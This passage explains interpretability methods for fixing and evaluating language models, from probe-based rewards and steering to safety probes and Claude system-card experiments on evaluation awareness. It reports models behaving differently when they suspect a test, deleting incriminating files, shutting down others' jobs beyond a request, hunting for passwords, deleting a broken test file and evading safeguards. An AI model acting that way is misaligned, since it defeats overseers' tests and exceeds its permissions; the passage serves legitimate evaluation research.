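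$$\Delta = \big(a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big) \cdot v.$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over the answer and $v$ is the trait's direction. The comparison with $y'$ corrects for prompts that give a high value whatever the answer. Fine-tuning on datasets with a high average $\Delta$ tended to push the model towards the trait.

### Steering during training

If the engineer needs the suspect transcripts, the same study describes a way to keep them. The researchers added the direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards.

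Steering a model toward sycophancy during training can keep it from learning to be sycophantic, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose matching the training answers requires a sycophancy level of 5, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 5. If steering already supplies it, training should change the weights little, and the model is still near 0 when the steering stops. If steering supplies 8, training may push the weights to −3 and produce a model that contradicts people, so the steering strength has to be about right.

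In two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, this method kept the traits from growing much. It also preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, better than subtracting the direction from the finished model did. The method requires evidence that the direction can control the trait, but not that the model ordinarily uses it. It protects only against traits that someone has named. A direction for sycophancy may also contain some ordinary warmth, which the model would then fail to learn from the transcripts.

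### Goodfire's internal rewards

The most ambitious repair is to use a probe's reading as the reward in reinforcement learning. The best-documented example comes from Goodfire, which says on its home page that using interpretability to guide training cut a language model's hallucinations by 58%. It reports no loss on standard benchmarks and puts the cost per intervention at about one ninetieth of that of a language-model judge. In April 2026, Goodfire launched Silico, a debugging platform that includes "health checks" for problems such as undertraining and an agent that plans and runs experiments. The product page gives no error rate for either.

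*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the claim, used Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about five million claims in Gemma's answers using web search, and it labelled 23% of them false. They used these labels to train probes on Gemma's activations to locate the claims in an answer and identify the false ones.

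When the probe gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, Gemma has to keep, correct or withdraw it. Gemini graded about 660,000 such attempts. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for withdrawals, learned to predict those grades, and their predictions are the reward. Withdrawals earn only about two thirds as much as corrections because they are easier, and an attempt earns nothing if it is vague or amounts to keeping the claim. Gemma itself judges whether an attempt is vague.

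Training a model against an internal signal can make the signal less informative, because the model may learn to change the activations the probe measures instead of its behaviour. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, so that the model in training could affect the reward only through the text it wrote. After training, the probes selected good corrections about equally well using activations from the frozen model or the trained one. The researchers note that this might change with further optimisation.

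### What the 58% consists of

The original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer on 999 test questions. In the full system, the probes keep running while the trained model writes, and each correction or withdrawal goes into the answer right after the claim it concerns. The model drafts 32 versions of each correction or withdrawal, and the probes help choose among them. Averaged over three training runs, these answers contained 9.6 false claims each. The model corrected or withdrew 3.1 of them but also disputed 0.9 true ones. Counting those disputed true claims as errors gives 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 per answer, 58% fewer than the original model made.

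A "corrected" claim is therefore still in the answer, followed by something like "actually, let me check that". Most of the reduction also depends on keeping the probes in place:

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Model trained with probe rewards, no probes running | 10% |
| Original model, probes running | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the graded attempts, probes running | 39% |
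| Model trained with probe rewards, probes running | 58% |

Using the trained model without the probes would give the 10%, while adding the probes to the original Gemma would give 31% without any reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit seems to come from the inserted corrections, after which the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The training still adds a lot, and it clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, although Prasad and colleagues evaluated the fine-tuned model on only one run.

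Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. But it kept almost none of the true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake, while the original Gemma kept between 29% and 44%. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, while explaining a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then went on discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

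The claim of no loss on benchmarks is slightly too strong. Nine of the ten scores moved by a point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. The evaluation was also unlikely to reveal a small loss of mathematical ability, because it missed most of that ability in the original model. The original Gemma scored 23.3 on the MATH benchmark, where Google reports 83.8. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may be responsible.

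The cost comparison is an estimate, because nobody trained a model with Gemini as the judge. Prasad and colleagues calculate that 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, whereas computing the probe rewards cost $3,818. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the same work, puts the whole training run at roughly $2,500, less than the paper gives for the rewards alone. The $3,818 excludes the cost of making the probes. At the same 3.5 cents per search, grading the 660,000 attempts would have cost about $23,000. Including this reduces the advantage in a first run from a factor of 90 to about 13, though later runs can reuse the probes.

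A Gemini judge might also have produced a better model, but Prasad and colleagues directly compared the probes with only one judge, Gemma itself. When the original Gemma drafted 256 attempts and the probes helped choose among them, 34% of the caught hallucinations were successfully corrected or withdrawn, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the attempts in words. So the activations contained information that Gemma couldn't use when asked to grade.

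Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. No independent group appears to have replicated the result. The closest published work includes *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports SAE latents that respond specifically to hallucinations when a model answers from supplied documents. This supports the idea that activations carry information about hallucinations, but the paper doesn't test that information as a reward. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* describes training in which a model splits its own answers into single facts and judges them without probes. Comparing this method directly with the probe-based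 one would be a good test of what the probes add.

The experiment is a success for probes, but it has little in common with writing software. A programmer can change one line and read the code to see what else depends on it. Goodfire needed hundreds of thousands of graded examples and a monitor that has to stay on, and it found the side effects by measuring them afterwards.

### Editing the weights

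Editing the weights comes closer to the ideal software fix, since it changes a few numbers in a finished model. It seems natural to look for where the model stores a piece of information and change it there.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to choose where to edit a fact in a model. They added noise to the model's representation of a name such as "Eiffel Tower", then looked for activations that, when restored, brought back the answer "Paris". Restoring activations in the middle layers worked best, so they edited the weights there, and the model then placed the tower in Rome.

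Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing had helped in choosing which layer to edit. For each of many facts, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit in that layer worked. The two were practically unrelated, even though the choice of layer mattered a great deal for the edit.

An edit can work at a different layer from the one where tracing finds the old answer, because each layer adds its output to a running total and the final total determines the answer. Suppose tracing finds that layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Paris". An engineer can leave layer 6 alone and make layer 10 add 5 to the score for "Rome", and the model will answer "Rome". Makelov and colleagues linked this mismatch between tracing and editing to their dormant pathways, since an edit can work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't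 ordinarily use for the fact.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a behavior is located in a model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked about as well as training the whole model.

Localisation can still help with repairs. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguished between components that look up a fact and those that merely affect the output. When they trained only the components that look up the fact, the changes held up better when they asked for the fact in a different format, and the model was harder to teach the old fact again. In the example, the edit to layer 10 leaves "Paris" in layer 6, where another kind of question may still bring it out. An engineer can change the answer by editing wherever that works,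 but to remove the information she needs to know how the model retrieves it.

Editing a model's weights takes little compute because it needs no large training run. But the billing chatbot's fault is a habit, and it is much less clear what to write into the weights to replace a habit than to replace a single answer like "Paris".

### Steering at run time

The engineer can also correct the activations while the chatbot answers. If $d$ is her latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{a}$ the average activation, she can remove only the excess:

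$$a' = a - \max\big(0,\ (a-\bar{a}) \cdot d\big)\, d.$$

When the latent is at or below its usual level, the second term is zero and the correction does nothing, so most calm conversations should be unaffected. The correction adds negligible computation, and she can turn it off in a minute. But she needs access to the activations on every request, which rules out most models that companies offer only through an online interface.

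Her intervention tests already provide most of the evidence she needs. She still has to rule out that the latent is a general control, as the "provocative" latent may have been. If it is, the correction would change how the chatbot talks to every upset customer, including those who are right. Steering can also reduce general ability somewhat. In the persona-vector study, subtracting a trait's direction from a finished model lowered its MMLU score, and stronger steering lowered it more. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, the fault returns as soon as someone deploys the model without the correction.

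### Leaving a probe running

A probe that only raises an alarm needs the least evidence. The activations must predict the fault on real traffic, but it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information or whether anyone can control it. Prediction on real traffic is difficult because developers usually train probes on data they have written or collected themselves.

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and emails out of messages to its AI agents, but for privacy reasons it couldn't train on its customers' messages. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes trained on invented messages and tested on real ones. The probes read the activations of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs alongside the main one. Probes on SAE latents lost much less accuracy when moved from invented messages to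 real ones than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same small model to find the personal data. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of personal data that the method finds and the share of what it flags that is personal data.) The probe was 10 to 500 times cheaper than large language models that did about as well, though Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* gives the range as 15 to 500 times.

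That customer story also credits the system with "best-in-class recall", recall being the share of personal data found. In the research post, however, a language model smaller than Llama and fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe's recall when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some cases, and says the advantage of probes is that more can be added with almost no overhead. The SAE's advantage over raw activations disappeared on English-only data. Overall, these results are more favourable to SAEs than most of the comparisons described earlier, but they come from one task.

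Google DeepMind has published more detailed error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe design the paper selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the requests.

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini |
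|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

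The linear probe nearly always fails on long prompts because it averages a score over all tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each, and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around them score −1 each. The average is −0.9998, so the prompt looks harmless. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. But taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they have more chances to score high by accident. One variant that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

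Training directly on long prompts was another option for Kramár and colleagues. An older probe design trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Rakuten's system avoids the problem by cutting messages into 128-token pieces.

Even a probe with a low false alarm rate can flag mostly harmless requests when attacks are rare. If, hypothetically, one request in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million short requests but also raise about 7,000 false alarms, so refusing every flagged request would be a bad product decision. Kramár and colleagues therefore accept the probe's classification only when its score is clearly high or low, and pass the remaining requests to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone when about 8% of requests were passed on, although the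 uncertainty is large.

In one paper's table of results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an overall error of 2.04%, lower than the 2.50% of a probe that the paper describes as better than all the language models tested. The stronger argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Google DeepMind has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so the rates on live traffic may differ, and the paper warns that the new probe designs do little against attackers who adapt to them.

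### A regression checklist

Whatever repair the engineer chooses, she should rerun the same tests before release and after every later update:

1. **The original fault, on new prompts.** She needs complaints that played no part in the diagnosis or the repair, including other wordings, longer conversations and other languages. If the repaired chatbot still accepts 2% of wrong amounts, 150 independent prompts will reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time, while 20 prompts will do so only a third of the time. If a probe is part of the repair, she should measure the fault with the probe both on and off, so that she knows how much depends on it.

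2. **Unrelated abilities.** She should repeat her earlier checks for side effects, above all the one on customers who are right about their bill, and add tests of general knowledge and of the length and tone of answers. She should also check that the unrepaired model gets roughly its published scores, as Gemma did not on MATH. Reading complete answers is worthwhile too, because an average can hide a failure like the court case that the model suddenly disowned.

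3. **Persistence after further training.** The next update may undo an edit, shift the activations that a probe or a steering direction depends on, or bring the fault back with new data. Before release, she can fine-tune a copy on some ordinary data and repeat the first two tests. She can also train a copy on a handful of examples of the old fault. If it relearns the habit much faster than a model that never had it, the repair probably suppressed the cause without removing it, and she will have to keep testing for it.

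## Weighing internal evidence against benchmarks and behavioural tests

If the repaired billing chatbot passes every test on the engineer's checklist but a probe still indicates that the chatbot tends to give in to upset customers, she has to decide which result to believe. AI companies face the same question before a release, with more at stake.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A behavioural test shows the fault directly. If the chatbot accepts a wrong amount in 12 of 200 test conversations, the engineer knows it has the fault without needing a theory of its internals. But to predict what it will do with customers, she has to assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, that the grader marks them correctly, and that the model doesn't behave differently in a test. She also can't tell from the score why a model passes. A chatbot may reject wrong amounts because it checks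 the bill or because it contradicts nearly everyone.

Internal evidence can sometimes tell such models apart, but it depends on assumptions about the interpretability tool. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from machine translation. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't reveal the doctor's sex, but Spanish grammar forces a choice. "El doctor" is a valid translation, so no accuracy score can show whether the model chose the masculine form because of the profession. A researcher might find a neuron that triggers the masculine form, but if all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors, the neuron could be responding to either the profession or the sex. Only new sentences, such as one about a female doctor, can show which.

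If the neuron does respond to the profession, the researcher can detect the bias from a single translation, whereas someone who sees only outputs would have to compare many. If she doesn't check this first, she may conclude that an unbiased model is biased.

### Defects of benchmarks

Benchmarks can be wrong too, although a score looks more objective than an interpretation. SWE-bench Verified, long one of the best-known tests of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests decide whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed tests make scores too low and prior exposure makes them too high, so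 nobody can tell from a score alone whether it overstates or understates a model's ability.

The 82 defective problems found in the audit are already 16% of the whole benchmark, which is enough to change the order of models whose scores differ by a few points. The audit doesn't show that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is defective, because OpenAI picked problems that models had failed, and a bad test is one reason for failing.

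A model can also score well on a benchmark without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. In natural language inference, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Lee and colleagues recount that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, because popular datasets contained accidental clues. Later work found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily rely on these clues. The benchmark score doesn't show whether a particular model does, so researchers have to test it on specially constructed sentences or examine its internals.

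Another problem with safety tests is that good models pass nearly all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the model gave harmless answers to 99.29% of harmful requests, compared with 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic notes that such tests are becoming saturated, meaning they can hardly distinguish one model from the next.

Even a perfect score on a behavioural test leaves room for doubt. Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action in 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit one, for instance by letting it delete evidence against itself. This result is compatible with a true rate of harmful action of up to 3%. The scenarios were also very similar to ones Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned how to behave in that kind of scenario specifically. In more than 80 of the 100 scenarios, the model wrote that the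 situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it undermines the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

### How much an alarm is worth

The engineer can work out how far an internal finding should change her mind. Say that about one in 20 of her earlier repairs failed, so she starts with a 5% probability that the chatbot still has the fault. Her tool detects 80% of such faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Among 1,000 models like hers, 50 would have the fault and the tool would report 40 of them. It would also report 95 of the 950 sound ones. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is therefore

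$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 30\%.$$

If the tool reports nothing, her model is one of the 10 faulty models that it misses or one of the 855 sound models that it clears:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{10}{10 + 855} \approx 1.2\%.$$

This is Bayes' rule, which is often easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by $0.8/0.1 = 8$, and silence multiplies them by $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$. The starting odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19 after an alarm.

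So even with a fairly good tool, an alarm is more likely to be false than true, because sound models are much more common than faulty ones. The alarm still makes a fault about six times as likely as before, which is a good reason to run more tests. If half of her earlier repairs had failed, the same alarm would raise the probability of a fault from 50% to 89%.

The false positive rate is usually uncertain, since few tools have had a large trial on fault-free models. Suppose the 10% comes from a trial in which the tool reported a fault in 2 of 20 sound models. The true rate could then plausibly lie anywhere between 1% and 32%:

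| True false positive rate | Probability of a fault after an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 32% | 12% | 1.5% |

To interpret a single alarm, the engineer needs only the average of the plausible false-alarm rates, weighted by their probabilities, so she doesn't have to pick one row of the table. If she had no idea of the rate before the trial, that average is 3/22, or about 14%, and the probability of a fault after an alarm is 24%. The table also shows how much she could learn by trying the tool on another 50 sound models. Those tests would hardly change the probability of a fault when the tool raises no alarm, which depends mostly on how many faults the tool misses.

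### Two alarms from the same data

If a second tool with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and the two tools make their mistakes independently, the engineer can multiply the odds by 8 again, which increases the probability of a fault from 30% to 77%.

But she may have trained both tools on the same conversations, in which the upset customers happened to write longer messages. Both tools may then be detecting length, and they will tend to be wrong about the same models. If the second tool repeats 90% of the first one's correct alarms and 70% of its false ones, both will report 36 of the 50 faulty models and about 67 of the 950 sound ones. A model that both tools report then has only a 35% probability of being faulty. If the second tool always agreed with the first, its alarm would add no information.

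An internal tool can also share data with a behavioural test. If the engineer records activations only while the chatbot answers her test prompts, and something about those prompts keeps the fault from appearing, the chatbot will pass the test and the tool will probably find nothing, both for the same reason. To make the evidence more independent, she has to vary what the tests have in common, such as the prompts, the labels or the grading model.

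### When the results agree and when they don't

With one behavioural result and one internal result, there are four possible combinations:

| | Internal tool finds nothing | Internal tool finds something worrying |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passes behavioural tests** | Check that the tests could have found the fault, then release and monitor | Turn the finding into new behavioural tests before release |
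| **Model fails behavioural tests** | Check the failure, then look for the cause by other means | Hold the release, and test the suspected cause before repairing it |

Two good results are reassuring only if a faulty model would have done badly on at least one of the tests. The engineer can check this by training a copy of the chatbot to have the fault and running the same tests on it. If the copy also gets two good results, the original's results are very weak evidence that it lacks the fault.

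The hardest case is a chatbot that passes the behavioural tests but sets off an alarm in the internal tool. Suppose the tests catch 70% of faults and wrongly fail 5% of sound models. Passing lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to 1.6%, and an independent alarm then raises it to about 12%. That is too low to call the chatbot faulty but high enough to justify more testing. She should work out what the chatbot would do if the finding were true and test for that, for example with angrier complaints, longer conversations and complaints copied from real logs.

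If one of the new tests reveals the fault, she no longer has to rely on the probe. If none does, the probability of a fault falls again, and she can release the chatbot and leave the probe running. How long she should search depends on how much harm the fault could do. Accepting a wrong bill costs the company some money, but the mistake can be corrected. If the model ran commands on the company's servers, she might withhold some permissions until she understood the alarm.

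When the chatbot fails and the tool finds nothing, the behavioural result should prevail. If she has seen the model accept wrong bills, nothing in the activations can show that it works correctly. She should first read the failed conversations, since the grader may have been wrong, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified often were. If the failures are real, the tool has missed the fault, which may depend on a layer it doesn't read or on something its dictionary lacks. She would do better to go back to the prompts and the training data than to keep searching the activations until she finds something.

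If the chatbot fails and the tool also finds something, the explanation may be so convincing that she forgets to test it. When a chatbot gives in to upset customers, a latent for upset customers will be active because the customers are upset, whether or not it contributes to the fault. The failed test is already enough reason to hold the release, but she needs to run the causal tests described earlier before using the internal finding to guide the repair.

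### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known case of a model that did well on its tests but whose internals looked worrying. Anthropic used an SAE to compare a version from early in the last stage of training with the final one. On tests for harmful behaviour, latents for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity rose most between the two versions. To find out whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the scenarios as tests, the researchers tried to suppress that recognition.

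They subtracted 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The results varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 remarks on a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered (highest) | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
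|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The figure of about 8% given earlier for this model therefore comes from the most effective of 14 directions on the most sensitive test. Most of the other directions produced between 0% and 5%. Some of the 8% is probably luck, since it is the highest of 14 results. Anthropic had also tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the answers.

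The experiment included a random control, in which Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen latents. This led to no harmful actions and reduced the remarks about tests by less than subtracting the chosen latents did, which is evidence against the explanation that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The control isn't strict, though, because a comparison with ten random directions can't give a p-value below 1/11 (about 0.09) for any single direction under the Monte Carlo test described earlier. Anthropic also didn't scale the four directions from prompt pairs to the same length as the latents, so the random latents aren't a fair comparison for them.

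Steering shows that these directions can control the behaviour. To find out whether the model ordinarily uses them, Anthropic had the earlier version answer each of the 100 temptations ten times, because the final version remarked on tests too often for the comparison to work. Among answers without such a remark, the activity of four of the latents distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones only slightly better than chance. These latents therefore probably play a small part in the model's ordinary good behaviour.

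It isn't clear why suppressing the directions made the model behave worse. The model may behave well because it predicts that someone is checking. But as Anthropic points out, recognising a possible test could also prompt it to apply its principles, which would involve no deception. The directions might contain ethical caution as well as evaluation awareness. The steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act.

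Zvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that evaluation awareness can't be the main reason for the model's good scores, because it also improved on tests it could not have told apart from real use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that even when Anthropic used steering to suppress evaluation awareness, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Anthropic steered only the new model, but it is still encouraging because the older ones misbehaved more often even without steering.

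Anthropic does not list any of this among its reasons for releasing Sonnet 4.5. Its account of the decision concerns capabilities and whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. But the finding did change Anthropic's opinion of its own tests. Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of testing before release.

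Anthropic soon acted on the same worry with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage that Willison quotes from the model's system card, the company chose not to publish full results from three families of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku had remarked on being in a test so often that Anthropic didn't trust the results. But Anthropic didn't need interpretability to make this decision, because the remarks were in the model's answers.

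### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on later models. With Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on most other behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes two interpretations from the system card. The model may be more likely to help with harmful requests in real use than in tests. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which would also help it recognise misuse in real use. Zvi suspects it wouldn't be hard to find out which is true, for example by checking whether the relevant directions are active during real attempts at misuse.

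It would also help to try the method on models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua has worked on models deliberately trained to act differently under evaluation. Researchers could check whether suppressing evaluation awareness in such a model brings out its behaviour outside tests or some other kind of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a better control. The researchers built the random directions the same way as the real ones, from pairs of sentences, but these sentences were about irrelevant matters, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. In an early version of the model, suppressing evaluation awareness again moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. The random directions had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude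 Opus 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic also tried to measure how often Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so, by applying an activation reader at the start of each of the model's turns. In automated behavioural tests, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness, usually only in the activations, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was 7 turns out of about 2,700, or 0.3%. This shows that the reader doesn't report tests everywhere, but it doesn't give the false positive rate on the behavioural tests. Those tests included scenes such as a customer trying to buy uranium on an illegal marketplace, which the reader might describe as a test even if the model had not. A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the reader.

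Anthropic regards repeated mentions of a concept in the reader's descriptions of a text as solid evidence that the model represents it. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file that its own changes had broken, and the reader's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. SAE latents showed no sign of a grader. Anthropic trusts the reader here because its descriptions mentioned the grader so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have a suitable latent. But these descriptions also share data, since they all come from one tool and one episode, and the instructions in that episode mentioned a reward for passing tests. If the reader inferred a grader from this context, it could repeat the same mistake across many tokens.

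Experiments on Mythos Preview also show how easily one can misread a worrying latent. In one session, an early version searched a computer's memory for passwords while a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic turned the latent up, the model largely stopped searching, often with an explicit refusal. The latent seems to make the model notice the danger, so a developer who blamed it for the search and suppressed it might have removed a restraint. In a related experiment, steering towards feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, because the model deliberated less before it acted.

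Anthropic writes that it sometimes fixed problems it found through internal evidence. During training, it regularly searched samples of the model's work for unusually high activity in latents for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. The search turned up a faulty episode in which the task involved deleting files but the model had no tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, while a latent for guilt was active. Rewarding this might have taught it to ignore restrictions. Anthropic doesn't say how many problems it fixed or whether ordinary monitoring would have caught them.

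Internal evidence also contributed to a formal decision about whether Anthropic's staff could use the first version widely. Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while researchers ran about a dozen kinds of tests, including one with evaluation awareness suppressed. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour came to light only later, in monitored internal use. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down everyone's similar jobs, despite a warning to be careful. The first version had passed its behavioural tests, and the internal checks had found nothing alarming either. Anthropic blames the short window and the lack of the very long sessions in which such things happen. Looking inside the model could not make up for the situations missing from the tests.

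Anthropic decided to offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. The evidence of this ability came from observing the model's behaviour.

The later cards follow much the same pattern. Anthropic reports that its successor, Mythos 5, still sometimes acts recklessly to complete a task, and that analyses of its internals indicate that it is aware the actions are transgressive. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more remarks about tests in that model than in other recent ones, while the automated tester Petri indicated the opposite. Anthropic went with its own measurement and kept its overall assessment of the risk at "very low".

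Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) puts the analyses of model internals in a chapter on the reliability of the assessment, next to a check for deliberate underperformance. This placement is sensible because the analyses help check whether the assessment's tests can be trusted. The summary rates the risk as very low because Opus 5 shows no new worrying properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which is already on general release. The evidence it cites on alignment comes from behavioural tests and from monitoring internal use, where attempts to get round restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

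### The dispute over interpretability as evaluation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants internal evidence to count for much more. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares the goal to a medical scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and he hopes to reach it by 2027. He thinks interpretability should work like a test set, which developers keep out of training so that training can't distort the result. Training may teach a model to look well behaved, but it isn't directly aimed at changing the activations that an interpretability tool reads.

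An interpretability tool, like a test set, stops being a reliable check once developers train against it. Anthropic says it never used latent activity as a reward for Mythos Preview, which would have been the most obvious way to do this. But it did sometimes change the training because of what it found in the latents. If a company keeps changing the training until its tool finds no problems, it may end up with a model whose faults the tool can't detect. This risk is smaller than with a direct reward, and nobody seems to have measured it. Leaving one interpretability tool unused until the final check would reduce the risk.

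Neel Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no present approach will give high confidence that a model isn't deceiving us. Current tools miss part of what a network represents, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable either, and he recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

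The earlier arithmetic supports him. When the engineer's tool flagged nothing, the probability of a fault fell from 5% to 1.2%, a useful reduction. To lower it from 5% to one in 10,000 with a single tool and the same false positive rate, she would need a tool that misses at most about one fault in 580. Establishing that with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 1,750 different planted faults without a miss, whereas AuditBench covered only 14.

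Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work have produced few practical results, and that this is unsurprising. In their view, a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and it may have no explanation that is both faithful and short enough for a person to understand. They would rather study what whole patterns of activation represent than build up an account from neurons and circuits.

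This is a strong objection to waiting for a complete account of a model before relying on internal evidence, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely come to agree. It is a much weaker objection to the experiments in the system cards, because a direction computed from "fictional" and "real" prompts is the kind of high-level pattern Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, and using it doesn't require a theory of the circuits behind it.

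Lee and colleagues think interpretability could be a richer form of evaluation than benchmarks if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods on these standards and find that none meets all three. Probing comes closest: it clearly passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. SAEs fail on reproducibility, because the latents depend on the training data and the same intervention can have different effects on similar inputs. Attention maps, which show the words a model attends to, fail all three. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest useful questions to ask about a particular finding.

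The claim that evaluation awareness keeps Claude models from misbehaving was falsifiable, because the random directions could have increased misbehaviour as much as the chosen ones. It is partly reproducible, since similar experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also found modest effects, but in Sonnet 4.5 the effect disappeared on the test about financial crimes. It is only weakly predictive, because the latents' activity is a poor guide to which answers will be harmful. A company could reasonably distrust a perfect test score because of such a finding, but could not use the finding to estimate how often the model will misbehave when it isn't being tested.
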